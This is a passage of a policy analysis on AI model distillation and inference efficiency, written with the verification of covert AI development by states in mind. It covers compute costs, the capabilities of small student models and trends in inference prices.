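Much of what the public knows about distillation in 2026 comes from a dispute over distillation by outsiders. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in order to train competing models. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, a figure that appears in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center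 for a New American Security, a Washington research organization.

Commentators disagree about how much this matters. CNAS treats it as a strategic vulnerability for the United States but acknowledges that nobody has been able to measure the gains directly. Toner says it is unclear how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress, and notes that an outsider cannot use it to steal an entire model. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that distillation itself is standard practice and that the offense is breaking into services and faking identities.

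These sources all concern companies that see only the text a commercial service shows them. The owner of a covert model has the teacher's parameters, which makes nearly every step of distillation easier.

An outsider who queries the teacher usually gets back one token at each position, while the owner can read the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. The owner also sees the complete reasoning trace. Companies that sell reasoning models typically hide most of this trace because it makes good training data, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum adds that developers can train a student on their own teacher model's internal activations, the numbers the teacher computes between input and output.

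The most effective current method, on-policy distillation, works best with this access because the developer needs the teacher's probabilities on text that the student wrote to score the student's attempt. An outsider can ask the teacher to grade or correct the attempt, but Song and Zheng find that this yields a score for the whole response or examples, not the probabilities. The owner can also retrain the teacher to be a better guide. In one approach that Song and Zheng describe, developers first train the teacher on faulty text from the student so that it learns to recover from the student's mistakes.

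The outsider's supply of data depends on a company that is trying to cut it off. Providers look for suspicious prompts, accounts, network addresses and patterns of use, which they can see because the outsider is using a model on their machines. An owner that distills its model on its own machines produces none of these signals and can generate as many tokens as its chips allow. The evidence from the dispute therefore probably understates what an owner could achieve. For verification, this also means that AI companies' monitoring for distillation would not detect a state distilling its own model.

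### The cost of a run

Busbridge and colleagues estimate the computation for a distillation run by adding up the student's training, the teacher's work on the same tokens and, if it does not exist yet, the teacher's own training. With the usual approximation of 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and a teacher that already exists, this comes to

C = 6 × N_S × D + 2 × N_T × D

where N_S is the number of parameters in the student, N_T the number of active parameters in the teacher, and D the number of tokens.

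Suppose the owner in the example trains the student on 1 trillion tokens generated by the teacher. Training the student takes 6 × 30 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the lowest training ceiling in the proposed agreements. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 100 billion × 1 trillion, or 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The two steps take about the same amount of arithmetic, but chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training, 40 percent of its peak at the usual precision, 1,000 of them can train the student in about 5 days. At the 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second assumed earlier for a running model, the same chips need about 12 days to generate the text.

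The 17-day total depends heavily on these rates. At the speed DeepSeek's service achieved when writing, generating the text alone would take about 17 days. Discarding half the answers would double the generation time. An owner could instead have the teacher read existing documents and record its probabilities, as in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments. At DeepSeek's reading speed, this would take about 8 days rather than 12.

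Many distillation runs are far smaller. According to CNAS, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on only 6.4 billion tokens of example answers. If the teacher in the example wrote that many tokens, 1,000 H100s would generate them in less than two hours, and training the student would take about 50 minutes.

An on-policy run can be even smaller. The student in *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) was trained first on 20,000 of the teacher's solutions and then on four of its own attempts at each of 50,000 tasks. If the example's student made as many attempts, at 10,000 tokens each, it would generate 2 billion tokens for the teacher to process. The table compares the three runs on 1,000 chips and on 32, the realistic minimum for holding the teacher in memory.

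| Run | Computation | On 1,000 H100s | On 32 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens written by the teacher | 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 17 days | 17 months |
| 6.4 billion tokens written by the teacher | 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.6 hours | 3.4 days |
| 2 billion tokens written by the student and scored by the teacher | 8.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 47 minutes | 1 day |

The figures for the smaller runs are probably too low. The on-policy run in the table comes to about 790 GPU hours, yet the Qwen team needed 1,800 for a student about a quarter of the size. Generating the student's attempts seems to take the most time. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a training step on two of Nvidia's B200 chips took 868 seconds when one teacher with 4 billion parameters scored the attempts. It took only 20 percent longer with three scoring models, one of them twice as large, because most of the time went into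 generating the student's text. Developers also use GPU hours on trials before they settle on a method. Even if the smaller runs needed ten times as many GPU hours, 1,000 chips would finish either of them in little more than a day.

Published experiments confirm that small clusters are enough for smaller teachers. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* used 32 H100s for its students with 4 and 8 billion parameters, 24 to train the student and 8 to generate text. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) used a single server with eight B200s to teach a 35-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly, with another version of the same model as its teacher.

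The small runs start with a student that can already read and write. Qwen3's distilled models first went through ordinary training on tens of trillions of tokens, and the tenfold saving applies only to the stages after that. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on the 36 trillion tokens the Qwen team used would take about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or more than six months on 1,000 H100s. An owner could avoid this by starting from a model a company has already published. Alibaba offers all its Qwen3 models for free download, including one with 32 billion parameters, so most of the student's training may have happened years earlier in another country.

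The owner of a covertly trained teacher will also have had more than enough chips to distill it. If the teacher trained on as many tokens as Llama 3.1-405B, its training took about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the trillion-token distillation would add 4 percent to that. A cluster of 3,000 H100s that had spent three months training the teacher could finish the distillation in under a week.

Whether distillation reduces the owner's total chip use depends on the size of the deployment. For 10,000 agents that read four new tokens for each one they write, the student needs 750 chips and the teacher 2,500. The trillion-token run uses about 16,800 chip-days, so saving 1,750 chips offsets it in about ten days. For 60 agents, the student saves only about 24 chips, which would take almost two years to offset the same run but under five days to offset the run with 6.4 billion tokens.

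Inspectors would therefore have little time to notice a distillation run at full speed. In the trillion-token case, the owner uses 1,000 chips, drawing about 1.5 megawatts, for two or three weeks, then runs the 10,000 agents on 750 chips. Until the student is ready, the owner's hardware has to do this work in addition to anything the teacher is already doing. After that, the owner can switch the teacher off or keep it for tasks the student cannot manage.

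## What small models keep and lose

Replacing the 2-trillion-parameter teacher with its 30-billion-parameter student saves hardware only if the student can do the owner's work. In published comparisons, small models keep most of a large model's skill at mathematics and programming, but they recall far fewer facts and do worse on long or unfamiliar tasks.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 together with several student models, which it made by training existing Qwen2.5 models on text that R1 had written. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on three tests. AIME is a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, MATH is a collection of mostly easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level.

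| Model | Total parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student reached 91 percent of R1's AIME score with about a twentieth of the parameters. It saved little computation, though, because R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token.

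An easy test can understate how much ability a smaller student loses. The 7-billion-parameter student scores 1.5 points below the 32-billion-parameter student on MATH, but 17 points below it on AIME, which is harder. Each GPQA Diamond question has four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. Of the points R1 scored above that level, the largest student kept 80 percent and the smallest kept 19 percent.

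Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. The student in the example is 67 times smaller than its teacher, which puts it between R1's 14-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter students in relative size. But its absolute size, which seems to matter more, is close to that of R1's largest student.

### What distillation adds to a very small student

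*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) used on-policy distillation to teach mathematics to three small student models. The teacher was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and the students had 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. When the models reasoned at length before answering, the teacher solved an average of 86 percent of problems across three tests, and the students solved 65, 39 and 29 percent.

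The student half the size of its teacher kept 76 percent of the teacher's score. R1's 32-billion-parameter student kept a larger share on AIME, though it was only a twentieth of its teacher's size. The comparison is loose because the tests differ and the Qwen3 students trained on only about 18,000 of their own attempts. The two smallest students did worst on AIME 2026, the hardest of the three tests, where they reached a tenth of the teacher's score or less.

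Distillation mostly made the students more reliable at problems they could already solve some of the time. Before distillation, the researchers had each student attempt every problem 32 or 48 times. In all 27 combinations of student, test and training method, the distilled student solved fewer problems in a single attempt than the original had solved at least once in those attempts. Problems the original had never solved contributed at most an eighth of the improvement. The 4-billion-parameter student was a partial exception, because the share of AIME 2026 problems it could solve at least once rose from 40 to 70 percent.

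The smallest students also lost the ability to finish their responses. A reasoning model has to write a marker that ends its reasoning before it gives an answer. Distillation can reinforce this marker only where the teacher would be likely to write it. Along a typical response that ran to the length limit, the teacher's probability of stopping never rose above about one in ten million. Training therefore kept the stops that followed a correct answer and removed most of the others. Before distillation, 52 percent of the 4-billion-parameter student's stops came with a correct answer, compared with 4 percent of the 0.6-billion-parameter student's, so the smaller student had almost no stops left after training.

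*Solving Without Stopping* also describes small students that wrote the correct value early but kept writing until they reached the limit. An owner would pay for the extra tokens. The researchers did not reward finished, correct answers, and a developer who did might avoid much of the problem. Students that answered without a separate reasoning phase still stopped normally.

### Two sizes of the same 2026 model

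Developers publish few direct comparisons between large 2026 models and their students. However, *DeepSeek-V4* reports DeepSeek's own scores for two sizes of one model, both reasoning at maximum length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. Flash is not Pro's student, but the company trained both by nearly the same methods on about the same amount of text, so most of the difference between their scores should come from size.

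| Test | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT, a mathematics competition (February 2026) | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Apex, very hard mathematics problems | 33.0% | 38.3% |
| Terminal Bench 2.0, tasks on a computer's command line | 56.9% | 67.9% |
| BrowseComp, difficult searches of the web | 73.2% | 83.4% |
| SimpleQA-Verified, short factual questions | 34.1% | 57.9% |

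Flash nearly matches Pro in competition mathematics and programming, trails it by about 10 points on the two agent tasks, and answers little more than half as many factual questions correctly. Part of its success in mathematics comes from writing more. On a second set of hard problems, Flash needed its maximum setting to match Pro's score at the next setting down.

The gap also widens on less familiar work. DeepSeek later tested both models on newer collections of command-line tasks and published the results in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Flash completed 82.7 percent of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Pro completed 87.9 percent. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where many tasks require expert scientific knowledge, Flash completed 7.0 percent and Pro 12.4 percent. Flash's score was therefore 94 percent of Pro's on the easier collection and 56 percent on the harder one.

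The same document contains the best evidence that size is not a fixed limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, has 552 billion parameters plus 196 billion in separate memory tables, and uses at most 16 billion per token. It beat V4-Pro on almost every agent test, scoring 90.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 31.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0. DeepSeek attributes the improvement in the final stages of training to better data and tasks, not to new algorithms. The last stage was on-policy distillation from more than 40 teacher models.

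A well-trained model can thus overtake an older one about twice its size, but a covert owner could also train the teacher with the new methods. V4.1-Flash still scored lower than V4-Pro, 39.1 percent to 42.7 percent, on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert-level problems. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, V4.1-Flash was well behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which completed 51.8 percent of the tasks. DeepSeek acknowledges that a gap with "giant models" remains on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

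### Why facts are the first thing to go

A skill such as long division is a short procedure that works on countless problems, and better training can fit it into fewer parameters. But a model has to store a founding date, because the date can't be derived from anything else. Storing a year from a 500-year range takes about 9 bits, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) found in experiments with artificial facts that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters can therefore hold 14 billion bits, which by the paper's estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Other researchers have since put the capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the teacher in the example can store 4 trillion bits and the student 60 billion.

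*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested how this limit affects real models by asking them 1,400 factual questions, from common knowledge to the work of obscure researchers. Across 93 models with published sizes, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. For models that use only some of their parameters per token, the total parameter count predicted the score better than the active count. The rarely used parameters that distillation removes therefore hold much of the teacher's knowledge.

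Li's formula predicts that the 67-fold reduction in the example would lower the student's score by about 29 points. The formula is only a rough guide for any one model, and it may understate the loss. It predicts a 12-point gap between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Pro, half the gap DeepSeek measured on SimpleQA-Verified, although that benchmark's questions differ from Li's.

Better training does not seem to help small models remember many more facts. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no clear improvement over time in the factual score for a given size. Li, who works at the company Pine AI, wrote the study alone, and other researchers would need to repeat the analysis before anyone relied on it heavily. If the finding is right, a covert owner who waits will get small models that reason better but don't remember much more.

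The owner can instead let the student look things up. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends this because even large models cannot memorize all public facts under ordinary training. In DeepSeek's tests on Humanity's Last Exam, web search and a programming tool raised Flash from 34.8 to 45.1 percent, above the 37.7 percent that Pro scored without them. Pro reached 48.2 percent with the same tools, so the gap between the two sizes barely changed. Looking things up also gives the student more text to process, and it works only if the student recognizes what it is missing.

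### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose a task has t steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability

P = pᵗ

A teacher that is 99 percent reliable at each step finishes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, while a student that is 97 percent reliable finishes it only 5 percent of the time. The two-point difference in reliability would hardly show on a test of single steps.

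Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task a model can finish with a given probability s, which is ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps. The teacher has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and the student one of about 23. If the models started over after each failure, the student would need about 21 attempts per finished task, compared with 2.7 for the teacher, which would more than outweigh the student's 3.3-fold saving in computation per token.

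The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake is the same at every step and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues tested what happens in practice with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. All the models except the two smallest, at 4 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect on the first step, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. Even the best of this group, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

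The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. Models made more new mistakes when the record contained more errors, and larger models were no less prone to this. If a student makes more early mistakes than its teacher, this effect would make the gap between them larger than the formula predicts.

Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided the problem. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many additions in a single reply, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it answered directly, but its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, completed more than 2,100. A student that reasons well may therefore do much better than pᵗ suggests. If the 97-percent student noticed and fixed two thirds of its mistakes, its remaining error rate would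 be 1 percent per step, the same as a teacher that fixed none.

Agents that write software can often catch their own mistakes by running the program. An agent that analyzes intelligence or plans an experiment may get no such feedback until much later, so the compounding formula probably describes its work better than it describes a software agent's.

### The narrow specialist

A covert owner may need a student that does only one thing well. Broad tests lower a student's score for forgetting dates or failing physics problems, even if the owner would never ask about them. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can let a developer build a model with close to the frontier's broad abilities using several times less computation, and expects a much larger reduction when the developer wants only a few specific abilities.

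The limit on stored facts supports this. If 7 billion parameters can hold the contents of Wikipedia and a library of textbooks, 30 billion leave plenty of room for one field. General-purpose small models recall few rare facts partly because such facts seldom appear in their training text. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* suggests that repeating those facts more often in training might help. That would be practical for a developer who cared about only one subject.

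Mathematics is the best-documented case. After DeepSeek released its R1 students, other groups trained them further with reinforcement learning on mathematical problems. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the results on AIME 2024. The 32-billion-parameter student's score rose from 72.6 to 79.7 percent, practically equal to the 79.8 percent of its teacher, which is 21 times bigger. The 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 55.5 to 69.8 percent, as good as that of the original 14-billion-parameter student. However, the test has only 30 problems, and mathematics is unusually well suited to small models because it requires few facts and a computer can check the answers.

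A model may also be persuasive without being large. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. He concludes that rules based on large amounts of computing power miss some dangerous uses, but accepts that nobody has fully proved that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can carry out the campaigns he considers.

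An owner who wanted several such abilities could train a specialist for each. Ten students the size of the one in the example would need ten chips, one to hold each student in memory. If each training run took as much compute as the 6.4-billion-token run described earlier, 1,000 chips could train all ten in about 26 hours, or in 11 days if each run took ten times as long as estimated. Owners therefore have less reason to run a large deployment when they can define the job in advance and collect enough examples of it.

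Specialization helps much less with work that spans several fields or changes along the way. An agent running a research program has to read papers, write software, interpret failures and decide what to try next. Ten specialist models could not do this unless something coordinated them, and a coordinating model would need much of the breadth that the specialists lack. The weak results of small models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 suggest the same difficulty, since those tasks combine programming with expert knowledge of a science.

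### Sending only the hard parts to the teacher

The owner could also keep the teacher running and use it only when the student is likely to fail. None of the studies above compared such a mixed system with a teacher alone, but the earlier example gives an idea of the possible saving.

Running 10,000 agents that read four new tokens for every token they write takes 2,500 chips with the teacher or 750 with the student. If the owner assigns a tenth of the tasks to the teacher from the start, the total is 925 chips, 250 for the teacher and 675 for the student. The owner keeps most of the saving in chips and gets the teacher's quality on the hardest tenth of the work, as long as something can identify those tasks in advance.

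Handing the teacher single steps in the middle of a task saves far less. The two models cannot share a KV cache, so the teacher has to read the task's history before it can write the next step. If hard steps occur throughout the task, the teacher reads almost everything the student has read or written. Reading takes as much computation as writing, so the teacher would still need close to 2,500 chips, on top of the student's 750. The owner could give the teacher a short summary instead, but it might leave out a detail the step depends on.

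Even handing the hardest steps to the teacher recovers only part of the lost reliability. Suppose that, for both models, half of all mistakes fall on the ten hardest steps of a 100-step task. The student then gets each hard step right 85 percent of the time and the teacher 95 percent. If the teacher takes over those ten steps, the chance of finishing the task rises from 4 to 13 percent, compared with 36 percent for the teacher alone. The remaining gap comes from the student's errors on the 90 easier steps.

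A very small student might be bad at judging when it needs the teacher's help, since the students in *Solving Without Stopping* that wrote past correct answers could not tell when they had finished. A system that combines student and teacher also requires the owner to keep a copy of the teacher in memory, so serving 60 agents would take at least 26 chips instead of one.

### Teachers beyond the public frontier

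Outside researchers can distill only the models they have access to, so there is probably no public test of how well a small model learns from a teacher far more capable than any released model. AI companies may have run such tests on their own unreleased models. Such teachers matter most for verification, because a state would risk covert training mainly to get a model better than any it could download.

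Some evidence suggests larger losses. In *Solving Without Stopping*, distillation rarely taught students to solve problems they had never solved before. If this also holds for larger students, a teacher's newest abilities would be the hardest to pass on, because no small model would have succeeded at them even occasionally. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) suggests a similar limit to its own distillation method. It describes distillation as economical and effective, but says that going beyond the limits of human intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

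However, the experiment covered only mathematics and students with at most 4 billion parameters, and the largest student learned to solve many problems it could not solve before. A 30-billion-parameter student might learn considerably more, especially from a teacher that wrote out new methods in full. If the student still could not do a few tasks, the owner could run one copy of the teacher for them on 32 chips.

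## How inference has become cheaper, and which gains a covert user could have

An owner can reduce the hardware needed by distilling a smaller model or by running the same model more efficiently. The earlier estimate of 500 H100s for 10,000 agents running the teacher already includes the gains from 8-bit numbers, large batches, and a model that uses a twentieth of its parameters for each token. With 16-bit numbers and every parameter in use, the same agents would need about 20,000 H100s, although a developer facing that requirement would have trained a smaller model.

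### Storing and reading less

Quantization rounds a model's numbers so that each takes up fewer bits. A 16-bit number can have 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. Engineers usually give each small block of parameters its own scale, so that the few available values cover only the range found in that block. The rounding still makes the model a little less accurate.

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested eight open models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on three sets of 10,000 questions. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduced the energy per question by a factor of 3 to 3.5, and each halving of the bits lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. On a test covering 285 graduate-level subjects, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 54.5 percent at 16 bits and 49.0 percent at 4. The 4-bit version needs 7 GB of memory and scored slightly better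 than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 at 16 bits, which needs 8 GB. An owner short of memory therefore does better with the larger model stored in fewer bits.

At 4 bits, the teacher's parameters would take up 1,000 GB instead of 2,000. Two servers with a total of 16 H100s could hold them, half the earlier minimum of 32 chips, and would have 280 GB left for KV caches. The gain in speed is less certain. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran one question at a time, and a chip used that way spends most of its time fetching parameters. In a large batch it spends more of its time on arithmetic, and an H100 has to convert 4-bit numbers to a longer format before it can do arithmetic on them.

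Using only part of the model for each token saves arithmetic but not memory. In each layer, a small component called a router picks a few parts of the model, called experts, to process the token. Google's engineers put the reduction in computation and data transfer at 10- to 100-fold (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, 2025). For the teacher model, the reduction is 20-fold.

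There is no simple figure for how much quality this sacrifices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, compared open models by their scores on GPQA Diamond and the price of running the test. Models that use all their parameters gave the best value at the lowest scores, but levelled off at around 60 percent correct. Above that, models with experts dominated. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the models with experts were often newer and better trained in other ways. They suspect that an expert must exceed a certain size to be useful, which would explain why the design does little for very small models.

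For agents with long histories, the KV cache can add more to hardware needs than the parameters do. With a cache like Llama 3.1-405B's, an agent with 120,000 tokens of history would need 62 GB, and 10,000 such agents would fill the memory of about 7,700 H100s. With DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache, they would fill 1,050. Compression also reduces the number of chips needed to reread the caches at 50 tokens per second per agent, from about 12,500 to 1,700. The earlier estimate of 3,700 chips for agents with long histories already assumes this compression.

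Sparse attention, which reads only selected parts of the cache, would reduce the number of chips further. If the teacher read a tenth of each cache, rereading would take about 170 chips, fewer than the 500 it needs for writing anyway, so the total would fall from 3,700 to 2,500. However, the model might miss a detail in a passage it skipped.

### Writing more tokens in each pass

A large model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to write one, because it can read them in parallel. Speculative decoding, or drafting, uses this by having a small, fast model guess the next few tokens. The large model processes all the guesses in one pass, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and then adds a token of its own. The standard rule for rejecting guesses leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged, so drafting does not reduce quality.

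If the small model drafts k tokens and the large one accepts each with probability a, a pass produces on average

(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a) tokens.

With four drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80 percent, the large model produces about 3.4 tokens per pass. It processes five tokens in that pass, so it does about 50 percent more arithmetic per token kept than it would without drafting. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3's built-in drafter, which predicts one token ahead, is right 80 to 90 percent of the time and makes the model generate text about 1.8 times as fast.

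Batching also spreads the work of fetching parameters over more tokens, but the tokens belong to different requests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that Nvidia's B200 chip delivered 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule with 64 questions at a time as with one, and the answers were just as good. Batching and drafting compete for idle arithmetic units. Once a large batch keeps those units busy, checking a wrong guess takes time that could have gone to other requests.

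Newer chips are better in nearly every respect. The B200, from the generation after the H100, reads memory about 2.4 times as fast and does 8-bit arithmetic about 2.25 times as fast. It draws 1,000 watts instead of 700, so the gain per watt is only about 1.6-fold. It can also do arithmetic directly on 4-bit numbers, at twice its 8-bit speed.

| Technique | Memory for one copy | Tokens per chip | Already in the 500-chip estimate? |
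|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | half | up to twice as many | yes |
| 4-bit instead of 8-bit parameters | about half | more, if fetching parameters takes most of the time | no |
| Part of the model per token | no change | about 20 times as many for the teacher | yes |
| Compressed KV cache | less for long texts | more for long texts | no, but in the long-history estimate |
| Sparse attention | no change | more for long texts | no |
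| Drafting | slightly more | more, mainly in small batches | no |
| Batching | more, for the extra caches | many times more | yes |
| Newer chips | no change, but fewer chips hold it | more than twice as many | no |

### Why the savings do not multiply

Suppose a chip running the teacher spends 40 percent of its time fetching parameters, 20 percent reading KV caches, and 40 percent on arithmetic and communication, though real chips do some of these things at the same time. Storing each parameter in 4 bits halves the fetching time, so each pass takes 80 percent as long as before.

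Adding a drafter that guesses one token ahead and is right four times in five lets each pass write 1.8 tokens on average, but it doubles the arithmetic and communication because the chip processes two tokens for every agent. A pass then takes 20 + 20 + 80 = 120 percent of the original time, so each token takes two thirds as long as it did originally, and about 330 chips are needed instead of 500. Multiplying the best-case gains, 2 for the 4-bit parameters and 1.8 for drafting, would have given an estimate of only 140 chips.

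The saving almost disappears for agents that read four new tokens for each one they write. In that example, 2,000 of the 2,500 chips are for reading, which is limited by arithmetic speed. Drafting does not speed up reading, and 4-bit parameters speed it up very little on an H100.

| Running the teacher for 10,000 agents | Writing only | With four newly read tokens per written token |
|---|---|---|
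| H100s, earlier estimate | 500 chips | 2,500 chips, 3.8 MW |
| H100s, with 4-bit parameters and drafting | 330 chips | 2,330 chips, 3.5 MW |
| B200s, same methods | 150 chips | 1,040 chips, 2.2 MW |
| B200s, also doing arithmetic in 4 bits | under 150 chips | about 590 chips, 1.3 MW |

An owner who already has H100s and a well-designed model can therefore save only about 7 percent in the more realistic case. The large reductions come from new chips or a smaller model like the student.

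The power figures are based on 1.5 kilowatts for each H100, scaled up for the B200. Google's data suggest this is slightly high. Elsworth and colleagues found that the AI chips used 58 percent of the energy for a typical prompt. The rest went to ordinary processors and memory, machines on standby, and cooling and other overhead. At that share, a 700-watt H100 would need 1.2 kilowatts in total.

### Why the published trends disagree

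Estimates of how fast inference is getting cheaper range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. The highest come from Epoch AI, which used data from April 2023 to March 2025 to find the cheapest model at each date that could match a given score on each of six tests. The price per token fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold.

Much of that decline comes from replacing large models with small ones, rather than from running the same models on less hardware. GPT-4 scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53 percent for $0.12, less than a three-hundredth of the price. Phi 4 has 14 billion parameters, and Microsoft trained it partly on text generated by larger models.

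Gundlach and colleagues found a much slower decline. They tracked the price of running a whole test from April 2024 to November 2025, including the tokens a model writes while it reasons. Among models that offered the best value when they appeared, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a mathematics test. It fell 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, but there were so few models that the data were also consistent with no decline.

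Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their results differ from Epoch AI's. First, reasoning models write more tokens, so a lower price per token doesn't make a test proportionally cheaper. Epoch AI left these models out for that reason, and found that for other models the cost of a test had fallen about as fast as the price per token. Second, Gundlach and colleagues used many more models, which probably matters, since Epoch AI accepted trends based on as few as four prices. Third, Epoch AI's data include the unusual early years of the market. This reason is less convincing, because Epoch AI's median rate of price decline rises to 200-fold a year when it uses only data from January 2024 onward.

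The rate also depends heavily on the score. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving GPQA Diamond scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the price for the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. A newly reached level of ability seems to get cheaper very quickly at first and more slowly later. The faster rates may therefore be more relevant to a covert owner whose model is near the frontier.

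A price also includes the seller's profit, which doesn't depend on how many chips the model needs. Any company can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, the price decline on the mathematics test was 4.7-fold a year instead of 11.7-fold. They attribute the difference to competition among companies with closed models, but Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking profits explained its own results.

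Gundlach and colleagues also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which left a gain of about threefold a year that they attribute to better algorithms. On GPQA Diamond the estimate is 3.2-fold, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. They divided by 1.43 to account for hardware, but their source puts the improvement in performance per dollar at about 30 percent a year. Dividing by 1.3 instead would give 3.5-fold, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

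This figure is the most useful for estimating how many chips a covert owner would need, because it comes closest to measuring computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the figure is much lower than other measures of efficiency progress, but gives it half the weight in its average of four estimates.

Customers who stay in the same tier of the market see smaller savings. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices fell by a factor of about 1.9 a year for economy models and 1.6 for mid-range models. Flagship prices showed no clear decline because developers charged far more for reasoning. The models in each tier were also improving, so these figures understate how much cheaper a fixed level of ability became.

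*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures capability per parameter instead of price. On reasoning tests, this measure doubles about every 3.5 months, which is an 11-fold rise each year. The method compares models with one another because nobody can measure capability in absolute terms. The law doesn't apply to factual knowledge, since Li found no clear improvement in factual scores at a given model size. Under the law, those scores would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year.

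Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that accuracy per watt improved 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, or 2.3-fold a year, for models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation. They attribute a 3.1-fold gain to better models and a 1.7-fold gain to better hardware. But the 3.1-fold gain is the rise in the share of questions the models answered correctly, from 23 to 71 percent, and the 1.7-fold gain is the fall in power draw, from about 290 to 170 watts. Neither measures how much less hardware the same work at the same quality would need. The team also reports that accuracy per joule, which accounts for the time each answer takes, improved 18-fold.

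Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy for the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, to 0.24 watt-hours. They attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. To find the median, they ranked Google's models by energy per prompt and took the figure for the model that handled the middle prompt. The median would therefore have dropped if Google had moved ordinary questions to a smaller model, even with no change in the energy each model used. The quality of the answers and the mix of questions may also have changed.

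Elsworth and colleagues list distillation, partial use of the model, quantization, drafting and larger batches among the likely causes, but don't give a separate gain for each. They add that smaller distilled models allow larger batches at the same speed, so even Google's engineers might struggle to separate the effects.

### Counting distillation twice

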